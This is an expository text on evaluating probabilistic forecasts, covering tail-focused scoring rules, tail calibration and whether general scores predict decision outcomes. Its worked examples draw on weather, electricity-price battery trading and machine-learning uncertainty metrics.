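The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst over all days but the best on the extreme days. The signal explains only a third of the variance, so a very high outcome is mostly luck. Outcomes above 1.64 average 2.06. On those days, the perfect forecaster's forecast mean averages 0.69, which is 1.37 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.19, which is 1.13 too high. When the signal is strong enough, the perfect forecaster does best on the extreme days too, so the dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

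Selecting days by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem. On days when the perfect forecaster's mean is 1, outcomes average 1, so the extremist's mean of 3.5 is plainly wrong. An evaluator can safely check what followed each warning, as long as she doesn't look only at who warned of each disaster.

The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Lerch and colleagues compared four models. A simple one predicted each variable from its own recent values, and a more flexible version let the coefficients and the volatility change over time. The other two added further economic variables. Over all quarters, the flexible single-variable model had the best CRPS and log score for both variables, both for the current quarter and for three quarters later.

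They then kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total. The simple model now came first on both scores at both horizons, and its log score at the longer horizon was 2.01, compared with 3.32 for the flexible one. For inflation, they kept only the quarters in the highest tenth. They describe the simple model as best here too, but in their figures a model with extra variables scores best in three of the four comparisons. All four models also appeared to forecast high inflation better at the longer horizon than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

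### Why a weight on the outcome breaks the log score

Keeping only the extreme days is the same as multiplying each day's score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for others. Milder weights fail too. If f is the true density, the expected weighted log score of a forecast p is

−∫ w(y) f(y) ln p(y) dy.

Let W be the integral of w(y)f(y), and define the density h(y) = w(y)f(y)/W. The expected score is then W times the expected log score of p when outcomes are drawn from h. Since the log score is strictly proper, the best forecast is h, not f.

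Suppose the true chance of a flood is 10% and the evaluator counts flood days ten times as heavily as dry ones. A forecaster who states q has an expected score of

−10 × 0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 1/1.9, or about 53%. A householder who loses ten times as much in a flood doesn't need this inflated figure. She should take the true 10% and choose a more cautious action.

The same distortion arises when a forecaster trains a model on data weighted towards extremes. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) deliberately uses such weighting, notes that the model then overestimates the probability of extreme events everywhere, and corrects the overestimate afterwards with separate data.

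*Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2008) describes how scoring only extreme outcomes can mislead risk managers. It compares N(0, 1) with a Student t distribution that has five degrees of freedom and the same variance. The t density is higher at every outcome below about −2.5, so if the evaluator scores only those outcomes, each one favors the t distribution, even when the normal is correct.

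### Conditional and censored likelihood

The repair for improper scores in *Properization* works here. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast, it turns the weighted log score into the conditional likelihood score of Diks and colleagues:

−w(y) ln( p(y) / ∫ w(x)p(x) dx ).

If w is 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, this score uses only outcomes above r and compares them with the forecast's distribution of outcomes above r. It suits an emergency manager who already knows that the river will flood and needs to predict how high the water will rise. It doesn't test the forecast's probability of a flood, because doubling every probability above r leaves the score unchanged.

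The censored likelihood score adds that information:

−w(y) ln p(y) − (1 − w(y)) ln(1 − ∫ w(x)p(x) dx).

With the same weight, an outcome above r gets its ordinary log score, and any other outcome gets minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of r or less. This score equals the conditional score plus the log score for the event of exceeding r. It corresponds to a bettor with logarithmic utility who can bet on each value above r but can place only a single bet on "r or less". The conditional score corresponds to the same bettor if the bookmaker returns all stakes whenever the outcome is r or less.

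### Weighted versions of the CRPS

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over thresholds, so an evaluator can put the weight on the thresholds instead of the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed this in 2011:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is proper because each Brier score in it is proper and the weights don't depend on the outcome. If only thresholds above r count, it equals the ordinary CRPS after raising every value below r to r, in both the forecast and the outcome. It therefore suits users who don't care how far below r the outcome falls. In Patton's simulated stock returns, shifting the weight towards large losses reversed the ranking of two forecasts.

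Gneiting and Ranjan also proposed weighting quantile levels. Since the CRPS is twice the average quantile loss, the weighted form is

2 ∫ v(α) QL_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα,

where v(α) is the weight on level α. The threshold version represents people with a fixed danger point, such as the height of a flood wall. The quantile version represents people who need the forecast's own extremes, such as a bank that sets aside money each day to cover its 1% quantile. On a calm day a fixed threshold may be far out of reach, so the threshold version hardly distinguishes between forecasts, while the quantile version still checks the bank's reserve.

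In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the conditional, censored and threshold-weighted scores all ranked the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. In the growth data, the flexible model regained its lead over the simple model. Its threshold-weighted CRPS for weak growth in the current quarter was 0.052, against 0.062.

A weight of zero below r makes these scores proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts that agree above r get the same score even if they differ below it. Adding the ordinary score to the weighted one gives a strictly proper score.

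### Concentrating on the tail doesn't settle the ranking

Proper tail scores can still rank wrong forecasts differently. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecasts are again the narrow N(0, 0.5²) and the wide N(0, 2²). The table shows how much each forecast's expected score exceeds the truth's when only the region above 2 counts.

| Excess expected score | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted log score (improper) | 0.180 | −0.033 |
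| Conditional likelihood | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.158 | 0.113 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.0001 | 0.0124 |

The improper score ranks the wide forecast above the true distribution. Both likelihood scores rank the wide forecast above the narrow one, while the weighted CRPS rates the narrow one much better. Yet the narrow forecast gives an outcome above 2 a probability of 0.003%, compared with 15.9% under the wide forecast and a true probability of 2.3%.

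The choices of people who can insure against an outcome above 2 explain this. Those whose cover costs less than 2.3% of the possible loss should buy it, but almost none of them do if they rely on the narrow forecast. Those whose cover costs between 2.3% and 15.9% shouldn't buy it, but they do if they rely on the wide forecast. The weighted CRPS counts all costs equally, so the second group, which covers a wider range of costs, matters more. An evaluator who wants to represent people who take cheap precautions against disaster has to give more weight to low costs as well as to high thresholds.

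*Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) makes the related objection that the weighted CRPS penalizes a probability that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. It proposes a strictly proper alternative with an asymmetry setting between 0 and 1, where 0.5 gives equal penalties. Suppose users can buy cover against the outcome exceeding a threshold. At a setting of 0.9, the formula gives users whose cover costs less than a tenth of the loss 81 times the weight of other users.

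### Too few extremes

The growth comparison is based on about eleven weak quarters. Differences between models were also generally less significant under the threshold-weighted CRPS than under the ordinary CRPS, although the ranking was similar.

A high threshold can favor the wrong forecast in a short record. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the censored likelihood and the threshold-weighted CRPS depend only on how much probability each forecast put beyond it, and the forecast that put less there scores better. If the truth is N(0, 1) and the threshold is 3, 87% of records of 100 independent days contain no outcome above it. In all of those records, the narrow forecast scores better than the truth under both rules, while the conditional likelihood gives a tie.

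Lerch and colleagues tested this with a true distribution that has a heavy right tail. One forecast was normal, and the other was an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution, so no user could do worse on average with the mixture than with the normal. With 100 observations, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood chose the mixture less often as the threshold rose, and wrongly chose the normal more often. When they made the normal the truth and compared the mixture with the heavy-tailed distribution, the same tests improved as the threshold rose. Part of that improvement may reflect the tests' tendency to favor lighter tails.

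They also found that tests using the ordinary log score were often better at detecting a difference. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, explains why. If one of two fixed forecasts is correct, the most powerful test compares their total log scores over all the data, because ordinary days also help show which one it is. This argument is weaker when both forecasts are wrong. The ordinary log score may then reliably pick the forecast that is better overall, even though a user exposed only to the tail would do better with the other.

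### What average scores can't detect

More data doesn't remove every difficulty in evaluating tail forecasts. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that, under any proper score with finite expected values, a forecast with a completely wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

Their construction mixes the true density with a small share λ of a heavier-tailed density. The inequalities that show why mixtures score better also show that the mixture's excess expected score is at most λ/(1 − λ) times the excess the true density would have if the heavier-tailed one were the truth. This bound shrinks to zero with λ. But however small λ is, the heavier-tailed density dominates the mixture far enough into the tail.

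For example, suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1) and a forecast gives it 99.9% weight, with the other 0.1% on a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The forecast's expected log score is less than 0.0007 worse than that of the true distribution. But its probability of an outcome above 6 is about 1 in 215,000, when the true probability is 1 in a billion, and the ratio of the forecast probability to the true one grows without limit as the threshold rises.

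Point forecasts of tail behavior have a worse problem, because the tail index, which describes how quickly a heavy tail thins out, is not elicitable. A mixture of two distributions with different indices has the index of the heavier tail, whatever the proportions. Under a strictly consistent score, each index would be the better report for its own distribution. The difference in expected score between the two reports changes linearly with the mixing proportion, so they must tie at some proportion. But strict consistency doesn't allow a tie, since one of the two reports is the mixture's true index. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, the tail index can't be elicited even jointly with any finite number of other well-behaved quantities, whereas Expected Shortfall can be elicited jointly with Value-at-Risk.

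*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to sets of scores. Its conclusion that no proper score can distinguish the truth from a forecast with the wrong tail is too strong, because a strictly proper score still gives the truth a better expected value. But the gap can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed amount of data is enough to detect every wrong tail. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users usually need a high quantile or Expected Shortfall, which average scores can assess, rather than the tail index.

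### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking directly whether forecasts of extremes are reliable. For a high threshold t, they compare how often outcomes exceed t with the average probability that the forecasts gave to this. They then take the outcomes that did exceed t and calculate

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the probability integral transform within the forecast's own tail. Correct forecasts again give uniform values. Selecting extreme outcomes is harmless here because a correct forecast passes both checks and an extremist fails them.

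Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration. In one example, the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between a uniform forecast from 0 to 2 and one from −1 to 1. The ordinary histogram of z is flat, because the first forecast fills its lower half and the second fills its upper half. But the chance of an outcome above 0.9 is 55% under the first forecast and 5% under the second, an average of 30%, when the true chance is 10%.

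As with ordinary calibration, a forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every day passes both checks.

### What better tails cost

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, measured the performance lost by training for tail calibration. They used three-day wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations and treated speeds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%, as extreme. They trained three types of model on the CRPS alone, then again with an extra term in the loss, which was either a penalty for tail miscalibration or a CRPS weighted towards speeds above the threshold. The table shows the percentage improvement on new data, so negative numbers mean worse performance.

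| Model and extra term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tail penalty | −4.8 | −187 | 65 |
| Linear model, weighted CRPS | −0.1 | −14 | 45 |
| Neural network with a fixed distribution shape, tail penalty | −0.1 | −16 | 2 |
| Neural network with a fixed distribution shape, weighted CRPS | −0.1 | 10 | 49 |
| Generative neural network, tail penalty | −1.0 | −42 | 57 |
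| Generative neural network, weighted CRPS | −0.2 | 1 | 49 |

The linear model was well calibrated overall to begin with, so the 187% worsening was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in the tail. At these settings, the weighted CRPS offered the better trade-off. It improved tail calibration by almost half in all three models and made the ordinary CRPS at most 0.2% worse.

Wessel and colleagues also trained each type of neural network 100 times on the CRPS alone, changing only the random elements of training. Within each type, the networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. Training with either extra term reduced this variation.

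A forecaster can instead correct the tail after training. In *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, Wessel and Allen (2026) divide the possible outcomes into ranges and use past z values to correct the shape of the forecast within each range. They then rescale the probabilities of the ranges to match observed frequencies. They tested this on a neural network's forecasts of hourly German electricity prices in 2019 and 2020. One of the ranges was negative prices, which occurred in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020.

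| Forecast | CRPS (euros per megawatt-hour) | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 |
| Recalibration by range | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 |

The original forecasts predicted negative prices with roughly the right overall frequency but put them too far below zero. Ordinary recalibration did not correct this error. Recalibration by range removed most of it but made the CRPS about 2% worse. Wessel and Allen consider that trade-off worthwhile when negative prices matter most. A trader with equal stakes at every price level, whose losses follow the CRPS, would still do slightly better with the original forecasts.

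## Does a better general score lead to better decisions?

Few users have losses that follow the CRPS exactly. Evaluators often use it to choose forecasts anyway, assuming that a better general score leads to better decisions. Researchers can test this assumption by simulating a user who acts on each competing forecast and adding up the losses from her decisions.

### Frost, heat and wind

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, ran such a test on two systems that forecast the weather in Europe. IFS ENS, the conventional ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, simulates the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points. ArchesWeatherGen, or Arches, is a machine-learning model trained on past weather to generate possible future states. For 2021, each system supplied 50 simulated outcomes per forecast, up to 15 days ahead.

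In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect her plants. Without protection they all die at a temperature of θ or below and all survive at θ + 3 °C or above, and the share d that dies falls in a straight line in between. Her cost is

- 10r·d if she does nothing;
- 10(1 − r)(1 − d) if she protects the plants.

A high r means that losing the crop is expensive compared with protecting it. Her best choice is to protect the crop when the expected value of d under the forecast exceeds 1 − r, so with r = 0.7 she protects it when she expects to lose more than 30% of it. This expected value depends only on the forecast probabilities for temperatures between θ and θ + 3. Raeth and Ludwig varied r, and varied θ from −4 to 4 °C, to represent different crops and costs.

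The heat task has the same form, with θ between 30 and 38 °C as the temperature at which harm to the public is greatest. In the wind task, the operator of an offshore wind farm promises a share of the farm's capacity in steps of 10%, or switches the turbines off. The operator earns more for a larger promise but pays a penalty for any shortfall.

For each task they calculated the observed cost, the average cost of the user's decisions in the actual weather. This is the proper score that her loss induces. They also measured decision calibration. A forecast is decision-calibrated for a user if the cost she expects when she believes it equals her observed cost. The cost gap is the difference between the two.

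### Where the weather models change places

The two systems had similar CRPS for temperature, though Arches was slightly worse for night temperatures 7 and 10 days ahead. They differed more clearly in the simulated decisions. The table shows the largest differences that Raeth and Ludwig report.

| Task | Observed cost of Arches, relative to IFS ENS | Cost gap of Arches, relative to IFS ENS |
|---|---|---|
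| Frost, low thresholds, 15 days ahead | up to 15% lower | up to 19% smaller |
| Frost, higher thresholds, 15 days ahead | up to 11% higher | up to 15% larger |
| Heat, high thresholds, 10 days ahead | up to 9% lower | up to 18% smaller |

A farmer with hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, should therefore prefer Arches, while one with sensitive plants should prefer IFS ENS. This is compatible with the near tie on the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over all temperature thresholds, so an advantage at some can cancel a disadvantage at others. The better system for heat protection also varied by region, with Arches doing better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

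Raeth and Ludwig think a general tendency to forecast too warm or too cold is unlikely to explain this pattern. Such a bias could produce it, because some users benefit from errors in the direction that causes them less loss. But the differences remained when errors in both directions caused the same loss, and the histograms of z showed no systematic bias 10 to 15 days ahead, where the differences were largest.

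In the wind task, the systems had similar scores and similar costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the operator's decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds and the loss treats errors similarly throughout, much as the CRPS does. But one day ahead, the lead time that matters most for selling wind power, IFS ENS had a slightly better CRPS while Arches had slightly lower costs.

### How strong is the weather evidence?

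Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for weather decisions, so they wrote plausible, stylised ones. They studied a single year and reported no significance tests. A few cold spells can affect many neighbouring places at once. The percentages in the table are the largest over many combinations of θ and r, so a typical user would see a smaller difference.

Raeth and Ludwig also compared the two systems with different weather records. They used the European Centre's own analysis for IFS ENS, and for Arches they used ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which it had trained. If one record contains more nights near the frost threshold, the costs can differ even when the two systems are equally skilful.

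A more basic problem with the cost gap is that it can reward overconfidence, because Raeth and Ludwig calculate it separately for each forecast and then average the absolute values. Suppose frost kills the whole crop on 20% of nights and does no damage on the others, and that failing to protect the crop from frost and protecting it needlessly each cost 5. A farmer with the correct forecast of 20% does nothing and expects a cost of 1. The actual cost is 0 on most nights and 5 on the rest, so her average gap is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. If the forecast always rules out frost, she makes the same decision and has the same actual costs, but she expects a cost of 0, so her average gap is only 1.

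If the evaluator averages the costs before taking the difference, the correct forecast has a gap of 0 and the overconfident one has a gap of 1, as they should. Raeth and Ludwig avoided this version because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Their version of the gap is also zero whenever the wind operator switches off, because that action has a fixed cost. The observed costs are therefore better evidence than the cost gaps. The reversals in the observed costs are smaller but still noticeable.

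### Trading a battery on price forecasts

Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, compared seven models on German electricity prices from late December 2018 to the end of 2023. In the decision they studied, the owner of a 10 MWh battery buys electricity in cheap hours of the next day and sells it in expensive ones.

The owner's profit depends on prices in several hours, so she needs a joint distribution of prices for all 24 hours. The energy score extends the CRPS to joint distributions by measuring distances between whole days of prices. In the table below, "linear" models predict each price from earlier prices and other data, then add random errors. "Flexible" models also let the spread of the distribution change with market conditions. The last column is for a very cautious owner of a four-hour battery, and a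 correct forecast would give 10%.

| Model | CRPS | Energy score | Days with profit below the forecast 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random past days | 56.3 | 291.1 | 7% |
| Last week's prices plus past errors | 29.2 | 160.6 | 41% |
| Linear, resampled errors | 13.5 | 79.2 | 32% |
| Linear, normal errors | 13.2 | 77.3 | 22% |
| Flexible, hours independent | 10.8 | 65.0 | 25% |
| Flexible, hours correlated | 10.8 | 62.7 | 17% |
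| Flexible, correlations by weekday | 10.8 | 62.7 | 17% |

The three flexible models have the same CRPS because their distributions for each single hour are identical. An evaluator using only the CRPS could not tell that two of them describe the dependence between hours better.

When the owner simply maximises her expected profit, the flexible models are best on both statistical and economic measures. But she needs only the mean price in each hour to do this, and these models also had the most accurate means. The agreement between the measures is therefore little evidence of whether scores for whole distributions predict profits.

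### When the owner dislikes risk

Hirsch and Ziel also simulated owners who maximise the Expected Shortfall of their profit (which they call conditional Value-at-Risk), meaning their average profit over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of outcomes. At 50%, the flexible model with correlated hours earned the most. At 25% and 10%, the linear model with resampled errors earned the most, although its CRPS was about a quarter higher than that of the flexible models.

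The likely reason is that this model understates risk. A very cautious owner who relied on it earned less than the model's forecast 10% quantile on nearly a third of days. If she believes risky trades are safe, she makes more of them, and in these five years they seem to have paid off.

If a user is willing to give up some profit for safety, total profit is the wrong measure of how well the forecast served her. A decision loss induces a proper score only if the user chooses her action using the same loss that the evaluator measures.

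An evaluator could account for her aims by using the quantity Z from the joint score for VaR and Expected Shortfall, with her profit as the outcome. Choosing her trades and the VaR together to maximise expected Z is the same as maximising Expected Shortfall, so the average of −Z at her actual profits is a proper score. This score can compare models even when they recommend different trades.

Hirsch and Ziel instead had every model forecast the VaR and Expected Shortfall of the trades that each model recommended. The flexible models gave the best forecasts for all sets of trades, so the results of the economic evaluation agree more closely with those of the CRPS and the energy score. Surprisingly, the random past days did well on some trades for very cautious owners, despite having by far the worst general scores.

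The results also depend on the rules of the simulated market. Many studies let the owner make only one purchase and one sale a day. When Hirsch and Ziel allowed up to 24 bids, cautious owners earned more, especially with the random past days and with the flexible model that treats hours as independent. These owners could spread their risk over several hours even if the forecast ignored correlations between hours. The simpler experiment had exaggerated the value of modelling those correlations.

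### A trading rule that rewards wrong forecasts

Several earlier studies judged price forecasts by a trading rule that limits the prices the owner accepts. She picks the hours with the lowest and highest median forecasts. She offers to buy in the low-price hour at no more than an upper quantile of that hour's forecast, and to sell in the high-price hour at no less than a lower quantile of that hour's forecast. In the version that Hirsch and Ziel analyse, she trades only if the market prices meet both limits.

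They show that this rule can earn more with a forecast that is too wide. Suppose the two prices are independent and normal, with means of €50 and €100 and standard deviations of €10, and the battery loses no energy. With the correct forecast and the 90% and 10% quantiles as limits, the owner buys below €62.8 and sells above €87.2. She trades on 81% of days and earns an average of €43.7 per MWh each day. If the forecast doubles both standard deviations, the limits become €75.6 and €74.4. She then trades on 99% of days and earns an average of €49.8.

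This doesn't contradict the result that decision losses induce proper scores, because the rule makes her turn down trades that she expects to be profitable. The wider forecast happens to offset the error in the rule.

### Which machine-learning metrics match decisions?

Machine-learning researchers often compare models without a particular user in mind. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether the usual metrics would rank models as any plausible group of users would. Let M(p, y) be a metric for a set of forecasts p and outcomes y, where lower is better. Let L_θ(p, y) be the average loss of a user with decision parameter θ who acts on those forecasts. The metric is decision-aligned with a family of decisions if there are nonnegative weights π(θ) and, for any given outcomes, a strictly increasing function h such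 that

h(M(p, y)) = ∫ L_θ(p, y) π(θ) dθ for every p.

The metric then orders all sets of forecasts exactly as the weighted group of users would, including ties.

For yes-or-no decisions, the log score, the Brier score and accuracy all pass. Schneider and colleagues call the weights behind all three pathological. They object that the log score emphasises users for whom one mistake is much worse than the other, the Brier score gives equal weight to every trade-off between the two mistakes, and accuracy counts only users for whom both mistakes are equally bad. Whether the Brier score's equal weights are pathological is a matter of judgement.

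A lower expected calibration error does not always lead to better decisions. This measure sorts forecasts into bins and compares the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event. Suppose the forecasts of rain for two days are 45% and 55%, both fall in the same bin, and it rains only on the first day. The average forecast matches the frequency of 50%, so the error is zero. Raising the first forecast to 55% increases the error to 5 points, although the change can only help people deciding what to do that day.

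If the second forecast had been 45%, the same change would have reduced the error from 5 points to zero. One forecast's effect on the metric depends on the other forecasts, whereas each user's loss is a sum over separate days. Schneider and colleagues proved that no metric with this kind of dependence can be aligned with such users. Two metrics that rank cases by the model's uncertainty fail for the same reason.

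For numerical outcomes, they consider a user who can either report the forecast mean μ and lose the squared error, or abstain at a cost λ, for example by asking an expert. She reports the mean if the forecast variance σ² is at most λ. Squared error isn't aligned with these users because it ignores the variance. The log score of a normal forecast is aligned if all variances and abstention costs exceed some small number ε. Weighting each user by 1/λ² gives

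∫_ε^∞ [(y − μ)²·1{σ² ≤ λ} + λ·1{σ² > λ}] λ⁻² dλ = (y − μ)²/σ² + ln(σ²/ε),

which is twice the log score plus a constant. Most of the weight goes to users who can abstain at almost no cost. Without the lower limit ε, the integral is infinite.

None of the metrics is aligned with users who select the k most promising cases from a list. Halving every stated probability leaves their selection unchanged but generally changes the log score. The definition is strict, since a metric fails if it gives different scores to forecasts that the users consider equal. Such a metric can still rank most models in a useful order.

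### Do the failures matter in practice?

Schneider and colleagues built alternative scores by choosing a family of decisions and weights they considered realistic, then adding up the users' losses. They tested these scores on ten classification models and ten regression models, with five datasets for each group. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. As expected, the new scores agreed best with the decisions they were designed for. Most standard metrics agreed little or not at all with decisions about abstaining or selecting cases.

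Their wind-power example is a harder test because the payoffs depend on market prices that nobody knows in advance. The operator bids only when the forecast is certain enough.

| Metric | Median τ with the operator's payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| First new score | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
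| Second new score | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.16 means the new scores put 58% of pairs in the right order, compared with 42% for the log score. All the ranges include zero. The log score was a poor guide for this operator, but the new scores were only slightly better than chance. Schneider and colleagues also report that their scores matched the payoffs in credit approval and peer-to-peer lending, even where the actual costs differed a lot from their assumed weights.

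### Learning a score from past results

An evaluator may have records of what past decisions earned but no formula for the user's loss. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) proposes learning a score from such records. The method applies the same increasing function ν to the forecast and the outcome, calculates the CRPS, and rescales the result. A neural network learns ν and the rescaling by fitting the score to the recorded results. The learned score remains proper because it is a threshold-weighted CRPS, where the weight at each threshold is the slope of ν.

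Shahroudi and colleagues generated artificial results from a weighted CRPS, and their method recovered the weights almost perfectly. They then used real demand and price data to simulate a fish distributor that decides each month how much tuna to buy. They trained the method on 120 months and tested it on the following 24. On one part of the data, τ between score and profit rose from −0.22 for the ordinary CRPS to 0.70 for the learned score, and on the other it rose from 0.51 to 0.79. They describe the average gain as 58%, but it is an absolute increase of 0.58 in τ.

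These values of τ compare months, because there was only one forecasting model. Some months are profitable whatever the forecast. If the distributor buys a tons at price c, sells at price p, pays h to store each unsold ton and faces demand d, its profit is

(p − c)d − (p − c)(d − a)⁺ − (c + h)(a − d)⁺,

where x⁺ means x if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is what the distributor would earn with perfect knowledge of demand, and only the other two depend on the forecast. A learned score can therefore track profit partly by recognising months with high demand. To show that it helps choose between forecasters, the test would have to include several of them.

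No choice of ν can make the weighted CRPS reproduce the distributor's loss exactly. The last two terms of the formula are a multiple of the quantile loss, so for given prices the distributor needs one particular quantile. A weighted CRPS can favor some levels of demand over others, but at each level it still counts all costs of precaution equally.

### Does a result for one decision carry over to another?

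A forecast chosen for one decision may do badly on a very similar one. Hirsch and Ziel illustrate this with batteries that take different times to charge. A simple version has four hours with these prices per MWh:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected price | €20 | €30 | €80 | €100 |
| Forecast price | €20 | €79 | €21 | €100 |

If the battery charges fully in one hour, the forecast leads to buying in hour 1 and selling in hour 4. This earns the maximum of €80 per MWh, even though the forecast is badly wrong about the hours in between. If the battery needs two hours to charge and two to discharge, the forecast leads to buying in hours 1 and 3 and selling in hours 2 and 4. This earns €15 per MWh, while buying in the first two hours and selling in the last two would have earned €65.

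The CRPS would have detected the errors in hours 2 and 3. Hirsch and Ziel therefore argue that a general score is the safer guide when a company may buy different equipment or use the forecasts for something else. They think it reasonable to expect a forecast with a good strictly proper score to perform well across a range of decisions. They think judging forecasts by the application alone makes most sense when the application is stable.

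Their expectation is sound for an average over many users, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions for any one of them. A test on one decision doesn't guarantee this either. In the frost task, for example, a result for hardy plants would have misled farmers with sensitive ones.

General scores are more informative when the gap between forecasts is large, as it was between the flexible price models and the two simplest ones. Even then, a forecast with a poor score can do well on some measures of success. The random past days had a CRPS five times that of the flexible models, but cautious owners who relied on them earned profits that were high relative to their variability. The forecasts were so vague that the owners made only very conservative trades.

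## Which loss should an evaluator choose, and should forecasters train on it?

A general score can favor a forecast that serves a particular user badly, so an evaluator has to decide whom the evaluation is for before choosing a loss. It may be for one known user, for a group whose decisions are roughly known, or for the public. The choice of loss also matters to forecasters, because a model that can't match the true distribution fits the data differently depending on the loss used to train it.

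### Who will use the forecast?

An evaluator with one known user should score forecasts by that user's loss. For the driver to the airport, this amounts to the quantile loss at level 0.9. That score isn't strictly proper, but it doesn't need to be, because two forecasts with the same 90% quantile are equally useful to the driver.

Evaluators rarely know a user's loss exactly. If a minute of lateness might be anywhere from 4 to 19 times as bad for the driver as a minute of waiting, her best allowance lies between the 80% and 95% quantiles. The evaluator can average the quantile loss over those levels. If one forecaster does better at all of them, it ranks higher whatever the exact ratio is within that range.

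When the evaluator knows who the users are, a Murphy diagram shows whether they would all prefer the same forecaster. If the curves cross, the evaluator has to weight the users, but rough weights may be enough. For example, one of the two calibrated rain forecasters from earlier says 0% or 67%, and the other says 33% or 100%. The first saves users with cheap cover 0.05 on average, and the second saves users with expensive cover the same amount, so the evaluator only needs to know which group has more money at stake.

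Nobody can list all the users of a public forecast, so the sensible choice is a strictly proper score, for which any departure from the true distribution makes the expected score worse. The CRPS suits a public whose losses grow in proportion to the size of the error, and the log score suits one that could be ruined by an outcome the forecast had ruled out. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. The log score gives extra weight to users who act on very small risks, so participants have more reason to refine very small probabilities on Metaculus than on Good Judgment Open.

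### Naming a functional or announcing the loss

According to Gneiting, evaluators of point forecasts can either tell forecasters the loss in advance or name an elicitable functional, such as the mean, and use any score consistent for it. If they do neither, forecasters have to guess what to report. The Livingston survey of economists, for example, asks for a forecast of inflation without specifying a mean, a median or something else.

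A forecaster who guesses wrong about which loss the evaluator will use can score very badly. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error, which divides the absolute error by the outcome. In his simulation of asset prices, the best forecast under this measure was barely above zero and had an average error of 1.00. The forecaster who reported the true mean had an average error of about 258,000, because some outcomes were tiny.

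Gneiting lets an evaluator either tell forecasters the exact loss or name the quantity to forecast, such as the mean. Patton accepts only the first option, because infinitely many losses are consistent for the mean and they can rank flawed forecasts differently. A forecaster who knows the true mean can report it under any of these losses, but any other forecaster needs the exact loss to decide which errors to reduce. The problem is worse when the outcome is known to have a symmetric distribution. The mean and the median are then equal, so losses designed for either are acceptable, and squared error and absolute error can rank the same forecasters differently.

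The same argument applies to density forecasts. If an evaluator asks for the whole distribution and promises only to use a proper score, forecasters know that they should report honestly but not which errors the score will penalize most.

Patton's advice is clearly right for a contest or a single client. With a public forecast, though, forecasters who tune their models to the announced loss may neglect errors that harm users with different losses. An evaluator can reduce that risk by announcing a score that gives weight to the losses of a wide range of users.

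### Is it better to report several scores?

Gneiting does not object to using several measures if they are all consistent for the same functional. He criticises the US Census Bureau's plan to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. No single set of estimates can minimise both, because the two measures have different optimal estimates. An evaluator who uses both should let forecasters submit a separate number for each.

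Proper scores can rank forecasts differently when every density is flawed, and combining the scores can hide the disagreement. When the truth is N(0, 1), the wide forecast N(0, 2²) beats the narrow forecast N(0, 0.5²) on the log score but loses to it on the CRPS. The two forecasts therefore have the same average rank, although a user whose loss matches either score would clearly prefer one of them. Patton warns that averaging over several measures can hide a real advantage under the one that matters.

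Extra scores are more useful for finding faults. Alexander and colleagues recommend using several when a forecast covers many quantities at once, because each score can miss some faults. The variogram score, for instance, is based on the differences between quantities, so it can't detect a forecast that is too high by the same amount for all of them.

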